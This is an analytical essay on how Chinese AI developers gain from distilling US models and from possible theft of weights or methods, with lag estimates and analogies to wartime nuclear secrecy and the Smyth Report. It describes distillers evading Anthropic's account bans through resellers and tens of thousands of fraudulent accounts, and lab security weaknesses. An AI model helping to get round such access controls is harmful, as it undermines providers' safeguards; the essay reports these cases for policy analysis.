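A student model can outperform its teacher if it learns from more than one teacher or is later improved by reinforcement learning. It can also do so if the developer can recognise the teacher's correct solutions and train the student only on those, since they are more accurate than the teacher's typical output. If a teacher solves a problem in 60 per cent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, four attempts produce at least one correct solution about 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.4⁴).

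Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute, who writes Interconnects, thinks a distilled model can pass the frontier. He gives the example of Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet, which was for a time ahead of the larger Opus, largely because the company had distilled it well from versions of Opus. He thinks it unlikely, however, that a distilled model will pass the frontier. By the time it has finished training, the leader has usually released a stronger model than the one it was distilled from.

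### The reported campaigns

Anthropic made the most detailed accusation on 23 February 2026. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers used resellers. These spread requests over many accounts and cloud services, so closing one account made little difference.

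Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on coding and on tasks that require a model to use software tools. DeepSeek collected Claude's reasoning, had Claude grade answers, and asked it for harmless versions of politically sensitive questions. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek used these versions to train its own models to avoid censored topics. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

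Anthropic also accused Alibaba. According to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Anthropic told two senators in a letter dated 10 June that operators affiliated with Alibaba had held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day. Anthropic warned in the letter that distillation would help China reach the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview sooner.

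*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington policy group, compiles both disclosures and notes that no outside party has verified the counts. The disclosures are still probably good evidence of who sent the queries, because Anthropic could match account details with named researchers and other companies had seen the same users.

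In a joint advisory in September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and concluded that it made their development times "significantly shorter".

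The advisory lists the American models that each company supposedly used, and some entries are puzzling. The teachers for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 include GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, seven months after R1. DeepSeek later released new versions of V3, so the agencies may have combined several generations under one name. Moonshot's teachers include GPT-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models.

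The agencies also state that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5. scaling01 notes that Anthropic launched Fable 5 only 37 days before Kimi K3 came out. That is too short to pre-train a large model but might be enough for a last round of fine-tuning. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3 (*How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*). The agencies may have records that settle the matter, but they have not published them.

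Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and AsiaOne published the results in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. In 2025 Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. By 2026 companies were selling software that automated such work.

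These documents show that distillation from American models is ordinary practice in China, and the people who wrote them had no reason to exaggerate it for Washington. They reveal less about the best Chinese models, because most of the projects trained small models for particular jobs, and a company secretly collecting millions of answers would be unlikely to mention it in a job advertisement.

### The volume of data and what training needs

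Lambert estimated in Interconnects that a typical exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which would put the three campaigns in the February disclosure at 150 to 400 billion tokens. The table applies the same rate to each company, though Alibaba's exchanges may have been longer or shorter.

| Company | Reported exchanges with Claude | Tokens at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5 to 4 billion |
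| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | 290 to 720 billion |

Pre-training uses many trillions of tokens, so even Alibaba's total would be a small addition. Fine-tuning uses far fewer. Epoch AI has estimated that R1 was fine-tuned on 6.4 billion tokens, and Olmo 3 used about 20 billion. MiniMax and Alibaba could therefore have collected several times as much data as a whole fine-tuning set contains. Lambert agrees that this much data could meaningfully improve a model.

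CNAS argues that even a third of the February total would exceed R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude", but it would be about 8 to 21 times as much. The companies also did not take equal shares, and DeepSeek's would have been smaller than R1's fine-tuning set. Lambert expects DeepSeek's share to have a negligible effect on its next large model, V4. He is probably right, since a good part of that data was grading and rewriting sensitive questions, though the *s1* experiment is a reason not to judge such data only by its amount.

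The totals may also understate how much Chinese developers distilled, because they include only the campaigns that Anthropic detected, and the developers used other companies' models too. But much of the traffic may have gone into sorting and correcting data the developers already had. Lambert adds that a teacher model's answers sometimes make a student model worse for reasons nobody fully understands, so a company can collect billions of tokens that it cannot use.

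### The dispute over the effect

Washington's strongest claim comes from an unnamed American official, who told Reuters that the government considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but promised nothing specific.

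All of these parties have an interest in the answer. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies and supports export controls on chips, and it cites the campaigns to argue that Chinese progress is not evidence against the controls. The American agencies belong to a government that was tightening those controls. Chinese developers want their progress credited to their own work. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the White House memorandum as an attempt to keep the competitive order aligned with American interests.

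The technical commentators also have interests, though less obvious ones. Lambert's institute trained Olmo 3 partly on other models' outputs. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the American AI company Zyphra, argues that people have greatly oversold distillation's effect, and acknowledges that Zyphra distils too. Their technical arguments can still be checked. The Zyphra researcher points out that distilled answers mostly give a model a start before reinforcement learning, which produces the larger gains. Without a teacher model, a model can make many attempts and train on the correct ones, though this takes more compute.

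According to the same essay, American companies also buy their starting data by paying experts in medicine, science or finance to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese companies could hire Chinese experts but prefer to use American models because it is cheaper and quicker. CNAS, however, suggests that Chinese developers may depend on distillation because China's industry for supplying such data is underdeveloped. Both could be right at different times, since losing access to American models now would hurt Chinese companies until they had built up a domestic supply of data.

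CNAS also argues that the campaigns would be "a remarkable strategic error" if they brought no benefit. This is a fair argument that they help, but not that they help a lot. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 400 billion tokens would cost $4 million, while CNAS puts the cost of a frontier training run at hundreds of millions. It would make sense for a company to spend $4 million for even a modest improvement.

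Statements from Chinese researchers deserve more weight because they go against the speakers' interest. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a Fudan researcher, who wants Chinese companies to "break free from their reliance on shortcuts". The Shanghai Jiao Tong team likewise warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. In *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, Cheung (2026) draws on Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 to conclude that distillation has become essential to the rise of Chinese models.

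The dates do not support the simple version of the official's claim, that distillation was the main cause of the narrowing. On Epoch AI's index, as SCSP reads the chart, the American lead shrank from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The September advisory dates the campaigns from late 2024, so most of the narrowing came before them, and the gap widened while they were under way. Earlier distillation may have gone undetected, since collections of ChatGPT's answers circulated freely in 2023. The gap might also have grown much more after January 2025 without the campaigns, because American companies were adding compute faster.

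Helen Toner, who directs a security research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, seems to have given the most balanced judgment. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026), she accepted that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models and that this lets them speed up or skip some phases of development. But she thought distillation was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary reason they follow so closely. She added that distillation, unlike stealing a model's weights, cannot copy the whole model.

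Distillation may be becoming less important as developers spend more of their compute on reinforcement learning. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* that distillation now helps most when a developer enters a field where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics, and needs first examples. He doubts that Chinese developers use the strongest American models to grade attempts during reinforcement learning, because that would be too expensive. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, and teams that build open training recipes have found that a smaller model's answers sometimes work better.

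### Estimates in months

None of the official accusations gives the time saved in months. Anthropic's February disclosure refers to "a fraction of the time", and the agencies' advisory refers only to significantly shorter development. Lambert doubts that anyone could easily express the benefit as a change in the lag.

According to CNAS, properly measuring the effect of distillation would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. The starting model, the developer's own data and the distilled data are all secret, and the two runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores are a poor substitute. Chinese models do relatively well at programming and less well at abstract puzzles, but one would expect that whether their developers had distilled programming ability or simply worked harder on skills that customers pay for.

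A rough calculation is still possible from Epoch AI's estimate that distillation saves several-fold in compute. Suppose it reduces the compute a follower needs by a factor k, and the follower's effective compute, counting both chips and better methods, grows by a factor g each year. Without distillation, the follower would have had to wait for its compute to grow by k, so

time saved = 12 × log k / log g months.

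| Reduction in compute needed | Compute grows fourfold a year | Compute grows tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 2 months | 1 month |
| 2 times | 6 months | 4 months |
| 4 times | 12 months | 7 months |

The growth rates are assumptions, and the bottom row is probably too high for a complete model because it applies the saving from distillation to everything a developer does. Most compute at AI companies goes into experiments, and much of the rest goes into pre-training and reinforcement learning, which a teacher's answers shorten only in part. Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average. If distillation had saved them twelve months, they would have trailed by nineteen without it, longer than any gap Epoch AI has measured since 2023.

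One to six months is therefore a reasonable guess for the time distillation saves on a leading Chinese model of 2026, probably in the lower half of that range if the company is good at reinforcement learning. The saving could be larger for a single skill that is new to the developer. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* would put the figure near the bottom of the range, since it predicts that losing access would not hurt Chinese developers badly. The agencies would presumably put it higher.

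Distillation also removes only part of the lag. A follower can collect answers only after the teacher model is available, and it then needs time to train. Alibaba's campaign lasted 45 days, and Epoch AI treats three months as a plausible length for a new training run. The leader can lengthen the wait by withholding its best model.

This limit affects what would happen if American companies deliberately slowed down, which tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) consider in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*. They divide Chinese capabilities into homegrown ones, which rest on domestic compute, talent and data, and those derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes. They focus on distillation because its influence is plausibly large and it is relatively easy to address. If American progress stopped, distillation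 could bring a follower close to the best available American model but would help much less beyond it, while homegrown capabilities would keep growing.

### After access tightened

In February Anthropic announced better detection, more information sharing with other companies, and stricter checks on the kinds of accounts that distillers had exploited. The new checks may have made access more expensive, but they did not stop the Alibaba campaign, which began two months later. It collected more exchanges in six and a half weeks than the February disclosure had attributed to all three earlier companies combined.

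The September advisory also recommended that companies subtly alter their answers when they suspect distillation, so that the data is less useful. This might work better than closing accounts, because the distiller may not notice until training goes wrong, but it could give honest customers worse answers. Even complete success would not take back what Chinese developers had already learned. CNAS points out that their published models can serve as teachers for other Chinese companies.

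Measurements from the autumn are too early to show an effect from the tighter rules. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, weeks after the advisory, and had probably collected most of its data before the advisory came out. A reply in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026), a discussion thread, puts the model six months behind on Epoch AI's index, slightly further than Kimi K3 was in July. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts it 93 days behind. These two estimates differ by more than the tighter rules could have changed the lag in a month.

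By late November there were warnings of delays. Ahmed's forecast of a lag of up to nine months combines several causes, including the crackdown on distillation, export controls and problems with chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. No Chinese developer has published a comparable estimate for losing access to American models' answers.

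## Theft of model weights and training secrets

A company can stop a distillation campaign, at least for a while, by closing the accounts behind it, but it cannot recall stolen weights, which keep working for anyone who has a copy. As of early December 2026, no government or company had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen the weights of a frontier model. Estimates of what such a theft would be worth therefore have to rely on thefts of other AI secrets, reviews of the companies' security and some arithmetic.

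### Weights, methods and chip designs

A follower that stole the weights of a finished model would have the leader's abilities as soon as its engineers got the model running on their own chips. They could confirm that the model was genuine by giving it hard problems. They could also distil it into another model using its full output probabilities, which ordinary customers cannot see.

The thief would also escape the leader's restrictions. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 widely and offers Claude Mythos 5 only by invitation, but ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the two have identical weights. They differ in the filters that block dangerous requests, which are separate from the weights, so anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5.

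The weights reveal little about how to build the next model. That knowledge is in the leader's training code, data, practice tasks and records of failed experiments. A follower with these could train better models on the same chips, and keep doing so after the stolen weights were out of date. But it would have to do the training itself, and some of the skill is tacit, such as judging early whether a training run is going wrong.

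Stolen chip designs are the furthest from a usable model, because the follower still needs a factory advanced enough to make the chips. Export controls keep China from buying the best chipmaking machines.

| Stolen | What the follower can do | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run, modify and distil the model | Chips to run it, and methods for the next one |
| Methods and code | Train better models with the same compute | Chips, skilled staff and months of training |
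| Chip designs | Make better chips, eventually | A sufficiently advanced factory |

### Prosecutions

The best-documented theft of AI secrets was of methods and chip designs. Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The pages described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) adds that some were blueprints for chips meant to make Google less dependent on Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips.

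While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own company. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. American authorities arrested him in March 2024.

In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that Ding had meant to help the Chinese government or known that he would. Chhabria let the trade-secret convictions stand, though he described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Marketplace's *AI labs are becoming espionage targets* (2026) reports that Ding received a prison sentence.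 He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company, as well as on a Chinese investment firm and three partnerships connected with that firm.

The prosecutors had to prove what Ding took and that it was secret, but not that it saved anyone time. It probably saved very little, because a new company could not have manufactured Google's chips, and much of the software would have been hard to use without them.

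A more recent case is still an allegation. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in a conference room. *Saudi national accused of planting recording device in OpenAI executive conference room* (Compton and Casiano, 2026) reports that the company used the room to discuss unpublished research and product plans. Al-Monitor's *Saudi employee arrested for allegedly bugging OpenAI office* (2026) notes that it was not clear at the time what the device had recorded, if anything. If the charge is true, the target was methods rather than model weights, which a recording of a meeting would not capture.

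In Arizona, an Israeli citizen pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal semiconductor design data and was sentenced to time served, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*.

Prosecutions cover only people who were caught, so they are a poor measure of how much theft occurs. Chinese models have kept trailing American ones by several months, which would be odd if their developers had the leaders' weights. But a government could keep a stolen model for its own agencies, and no public test would show it.

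### Warnings and security assessments

Former American officials think Chinese intelligence is trying to steal secrets from AI companies. At a House Intelligence Committee hearing on 21 July 2026, Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said China's Ministry of State Security would now be "looking at frontier model companies". H. R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said American counterintelligence had fallen far behind, partly because the fight against terrorism had drawn resources away. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), Defense One's report on the hearing, adds that the White House has told security agencies to help protect AI but has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence programme like the one for quantum technology.

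At other hearings that year, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, argued that China's weaknesses in capital, talent and semiconductors push it towards theft, which he called competing "through illegitimate means" (Mahmood, 2026). David Shedd, a former acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, described a campaign that combines hacking, human spies, academic collaboration and investment (IANS, *US warns China stealing AI secrets*). Their testimony concerned China's intentions and past thefts in other fields. The main official accusation about frontier models, made in the September advisory covered by *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026), concerns distillation.

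There is better evidence that a capable state could succeed. RAND, a research institute with long ties to the US military, has defined five levels of security for model weights. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal groups, while levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop state-backed attackers. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below level 3.

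Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair complaint about the exact rating, but Anthropic's own position is similar, and a company has little reason to exaggerate its security weaknesses. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic treated sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and said that no frontier developer, itself included, was secure enough against them.

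A developer can cut off someone who is using its model without permission, but not someone who has copied the weights. In the spring of 2026, a few contractors at outside firms gained unauthorised use of several Anthropic models, including Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out, and nobody took any weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

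### How a lag returns after a theft

Suppose a theft brings a follower level with the leader. From then on the leader makes one month of progress each month, and the follower makes a fraction r of that. After t months,

gap = (1 − r) × t.

If r is 0.7, the follower falls 0.3 months further behind every month, and a seven-month gap returns after about 23 months (7 / 0.3). At r = 0.5 it takes 14 months, and at r = 0.9 nearly six years.

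After the gap returns, the theft still saves the follower seven months. Without it, the same follower would have gone from seven months behind to fourteen over those 23 months, instead of ending up seven behind.

However, r = 0.7 appears too low for Chinese models. A follower at that rate would fall another 3.6 months behind every year, but their lag has averaged about seven months since 2023 and was, if anything, shorter in 2026. A steady lag means that r is close to 1, and at r = 1 the gap would never reopen.

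The likely explanation is that a follower moves faster when it has someone to follow. It can distil the leader's models, read about what worked and avoid some dead ends. Once it draws level, it loses these advantages. Suppose, then, that the follower's pace is 0.7 when it is level with the leader and rises steadily to 1 when it is seven months behind. The gap after a theft becomes

gap = 7 × (1 − e^(−0.3t / 7)),

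and without a theft it stays at seven months.

| Months after the theft | Gap at a fixed pace of 0.7 | Time saved | Gap if pace depends on distance | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 12 | 3.6 | 7 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 23 | 6.9 | 7 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| 36 | 10.8 | 7 | 5.5 | 1.5 |

The version in the right-hand columns fits the record better. It implies that the gap takes longer to return than the simple formula suggests, but that the benefit of a single theft gradually disappears. In both versions 0.7 is a guess, because no Chinese developer has yet had to work at the frontier without an American model ahead of it.

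### Newer models and faster research

A theft closes the gap completely only if the stolen model is the leader's best. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had a model, Model 2, that was more capable than Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026)). The company was using both models heavily for coding, agent work and producing data, and had no plans to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

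If the leader's best model is u months ahead of the stolen one, the simple formula becomes

gap = u + (1 − r) × t.

With r = 0.7 and u = 2, a seven-month gap returns after about 17 months instead of 23. With u = 4, it returns after ten. Anthropic said the improvement from Model 2 did not match the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos, so u may be small in that case, but outsiders cannot measure it. A thief who stole the unreleased model instead would be level with the leader and ahead of any publicly available model.

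The gap would return more slowly if the stolen model sped up the follower's research. Anthropic says AI makes its internal AI research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). If a stolen model multiplied the follower's pace by m, the gap would be (1 − m × r) × t. With r = 0.7 and m = 1.2, a seven-month lag would take 44 months to return. Above m = 1.43, the follower would overtake the leader.

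That overstates the follower's gain, because the follower already has its own models to help with research, and the stolen one helps only to the extent that it is better. If the follower's own models make its researchers 1.3 times as fast and the stolen one would make them 1.5 times as fast, m is 1.5 / 1.3, or about 1.15, and the gap returns in 36 months. The advantage also shrinks as the leader moves on to better research models. It would be larger if models became so good at research that having one a few months more advanced made research several times as fast.

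*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is the best-known attempt to put numbers on such a theft, and it rests on similar assumptions. In the scenario, a Chinese developer is about six months behind the American leader. In February 2027 China steals the weights of a model that has tripled the pace at which the leader improves its methods. By the autumn the Chinese developer is two months behind. If the theft had closed the gap entirely, a two-month lag eight months later would correspond to r = 0.75. But the scenario's numbers are themselves assumptions, so they don't independently support the guess of 0.7.

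### Compute and the number of copies

A follower with stolen weights still needs chips to run the model, and needs more of them to run more copies at once.

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis in which the United States had about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14 per cent. If both countries ran the same model on the same fraction of their chips, China would have about 19 copies for every 100 American ones.

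These shares are more than a year old, and Chinese developers can use more compute than China contains, because they rent it from cloud companies abroad and train in data centres in Southeast Asia. But a government that had stolen weights would probably hesitate to put them in a foreign company's data centre. American officials also believe that DeepSeek trained a model on smuggled Nvidia chips, and in January 2026 the Trump administration made it easier to license sales of the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip.

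A few copies of a model are enough for some military purposes, such as looking for flaws in a rival's networks. At a Senate hearing in June 2026, Senator Mark Warner said that in a test Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed this to the head of the National Security Agency. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) adds that the agency declined to comment. A follower with that model could do a lot of damage with a small data centre, so its lack of chips would hardly protect its rivals. The theft might add less than Warner's account suggests, though. More than a hundred cybersecurity specialists told the administration in the same month that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws.

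Research is different, because a developer wants to run thousands of copies of the model and also needs compute for the experiments they propose. This is a rough reason to expect r to be below 1 after a theft. If the pace of research rose with the square root of compute, a follower with the same model and 14 / 74 of the leader's compute would move at 0.43 of the leader's pace, and a seven-month gap would return in about a year. If it rose only with the fifth root, r would be 0.72 and the gap would take about 25 months to return. Nobody knows the right exponent, and national shares of compute are only a loose guide to what a single developer has.

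Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, has told Congress that China's lack of advanced chips is "the central bottleneck" keeping it from overtaking the United States. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, took a similar view at the July hearing and criticised the relaxed export rules. Both favour strict controls, but chips do seem to limit a follower much as plutonium limited the Soviet project, except that China already has enough chips to run a stolen model on a limited scale.

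### The case that methods matter more

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that protecting training methods was arguably more urgent than protecting weights. The weights of that year's models would soon be obsolete, he reasoned, but AI labs were already developing the methods for building much more powerful ones, with far less protection.

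Among the Chinese steel plants of the 1950s, only those that received Soviet training as well as machines kept their advantage. Stolen weights are like machines that came without training, and they go out of date faster, since a frontier model has a successor within months.

The compute calculation that gave a rough figure for distillation also applies to stolen methods. Suppose the leader's unpublished methods let it reach a given level with a third of the compute the follower would need. Learning them would save the follower 12 × log 3 / log g months, where g is the yearly growth factor of its effective compute. That is six to ten months if its compute grows fourfold to tenfold a year. A new training run might take three months, so the methods would be worth about as much as the weights but would arrive later. They might also make the follower permanently faster. Raising r from 0.7 to 0.8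 would save another 1.2 months each year.

The factor of three is the weak point because Chinese developers have skilled researchers and publish strong methods of their own, so the leader's secrets may be worth much less than that to them. Stolen secrets also go out of date unless a source inside keeps reporting, as Fuchs did. Employees who change jobs carry some of the same knowledge to competitors without stealing any files.

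Whether stolen weights or stolen training methods would save more time depends on why Chinese developers trail. If the main reason is a lack of compute, stolen methods would only partly help, while stolen weights would let them skip a training run they lack the compute to do. The fivefold difference in compute makes this the more likely case. Over a year or two, then, the weights of a leading model would probably save a Chinese follower more time than its training methods, particularly in hacking, where even a few running copies can do a lot. Over five years the methods could well save more time, provided the follower had the chips to use them.

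## Open publication, from the Smyth Report to open-weight AI

Followers learn many of a leader's methods from published papers, so they don't have to steal them. In 1939 physicists argued over whether to stop publishing on nuclear fission, and AI developers have had much the same argument since 2019.

### The voluntary halt in fission research

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to New York, tried to persuade other physicists to keep their results secret before anyone knew whether a bomb was possible. When he raised the idea with Enrico Fermi in January 1939, Fermi replied, "Nuts!" In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that if uranium released neutrons when it split, a chain reaction might follow, and that physicists should perhaps not publish their results. He promised to cable if they agreed on anything. No cable came, and in March Joliot's team published its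 finding that fission does release neutrons.

Szilard's plan nearly worked, according to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976). Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately. Two leading British physicists promised support, and the American groups agreed to wait. Joliot refused because he disliked secrecy and doubted that everyone would keep to the plan. An inaccurate press release had also led him to think that a Washington laboratory had already announced the main result.

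On 22 April 1939 French physicists published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. One physicist warned the British government, and two groups of German scientists wrote separately to theirs. The paper led at least two countries to start official research sooner. Only the laboratories in Paris and New York were measuring these neutrons at the time, so if both had withheld their results, other countries might have been delayed by some months.

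After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American journals carried on. In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a paper from Berkeley on neptunium, the first step from ordinary uranium to plutonium, and physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists before printing them. The committee cleared the harmless papers and circulated the rest to a few researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers later with their original dates. The government took no part. Szilard had proposed nearly the same plan a year earlier, but physicists who would have opposed it even six months before now accepted it because the French army was collapsing.

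One result that American physicists withheld was that carbon could be used in a reactor, which needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi and Herbert Anderson found this in the spring of 1940. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish, but gave way to a senior colleague. Later that year German physicists measured carbon themselves and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's result could have changed the course of the war. The effect might have been smaller, because at least one German physicist suspected that impure graphite had spoiled the measurement, and the army seems to have judged purer graphite too expensive.

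In the other important paper, Louis Turner of Princeton predicted that a reactor could make the element later named plutonium. In May 1940 Szilard persuaded him to hold the paper back, and it appeared only in the spring of 1946. By then the army wanted to release wartime research and said in a statement that there was "much that can be disclosed at the present time" (quoted in APS News, 2024).

### What the silence gave away

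Physicists published about a hundred papers on fission in 1939. Early in 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals for work on fission and found none. He concluded from this absence that the Americans were working on a bomb in secret.

Flerov wrote to Igor Kurchatov, his former superior, with pages of calculations and a sketch of a gun-type bomb. When he got no reply, he wrote to Stalin. It is unclear whether Stalin saw the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, and Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, judges that the letter was not decisive. By then Moscow had the British MAUD report, which was far better evidence, so Flerov's inference probably saved the Soviet project little or no time.

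The same halt in publication may have mattered more to Soviet intelligence. Shamberg writes that Leonid Kvasnikov, who ran its scientific branch, also noticed that Western journals had stopped printing articles on uranium. He asked his officers in America, Britain, France and Germany to find out where the research was being done. Censorship hid the results but helped the spies work out what to look for. Continuing to publish a few harmless papers might have hidden the halt better.

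### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, a history of the bomb project. The book soon became known as the Smyth Report, after its author, Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on the project.

The Smyth Report's sponsors wanted it for different reasons. Smyth later wrote that it might help to justify the money spent, but that explaining the enormous change in world politics was far more important. Leslie Groves wanted it to set the limits of what people could discuss, so that anyone who disclosed more risked prosecution. He also thought newspapers would soon work out the general picture. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *smyth report chemical weapon coverup* (2017), sees the planning of early 1945 as when officials first seriously considered how secrecy could fit with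 democracy. James Chadwick, who led the British scientists in America, was alarmed when he read the manuscript, but Groves and James Conant persuaded him that releasing some facts would help to protect the essential ones.

Smyth and the army's reviewers agreed on rules for what to include. A fact had to help readers understand the project or be useful to scientists. It also had to meet at least one of these conditions:

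- competent scientists already knew it or could work it out;
- it had no real bearing on making bombs;
- fifteen scientists in a well-equipped college laboratory could discover it within a year.

The last condition roughly limited how much time a follower could save, since it allowed a secret to be published only if a small team could discover it within a year.

Readers of the Smyth Report learned the physics of chain reactions, which ways of making fissile material had worked, and roughly how the plants operated. Reviewers removed the design of the bomb, the metallurgy of plutonium and much of the chemistry. *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* (Graham, 2025) argues that these omissions deliberately misled other countries into thinking that physics was the hard part. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, objected in a published reply that the information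 was accurate and the purpose was to mark where secrecy began. He is right that the report was not misinformation, since Smyth stated in the preface that secrecy had affected its content and emphasis, but it did leave out much of the most difficult work, as Graham says, including skills that are hard to learn from any document.

Outsiders could work out some of what the book left out. A group at the University of Pennsylvania, which had worked on radar and sonar but not on the bomb, held seminars on the bomb's physics and submitted a long manuscript for publication in 1946. According to another reply to Graham, from the son of one member, security concerns delayed the manuscript until 1948, and officials persuaded the group to drop a discussion of implosion.

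Soviet translators had a Russian edition of the Smyth Report typeset by mid-November 1945. A state publisher issued about 30,000 copies in January 1946, and Soviet engineers consulted the book when they ran into specific problems. Very few of them could see the stolen documents, but anyone could read and cite the report, so it could spread knowledge throughout the rapidly growing project.

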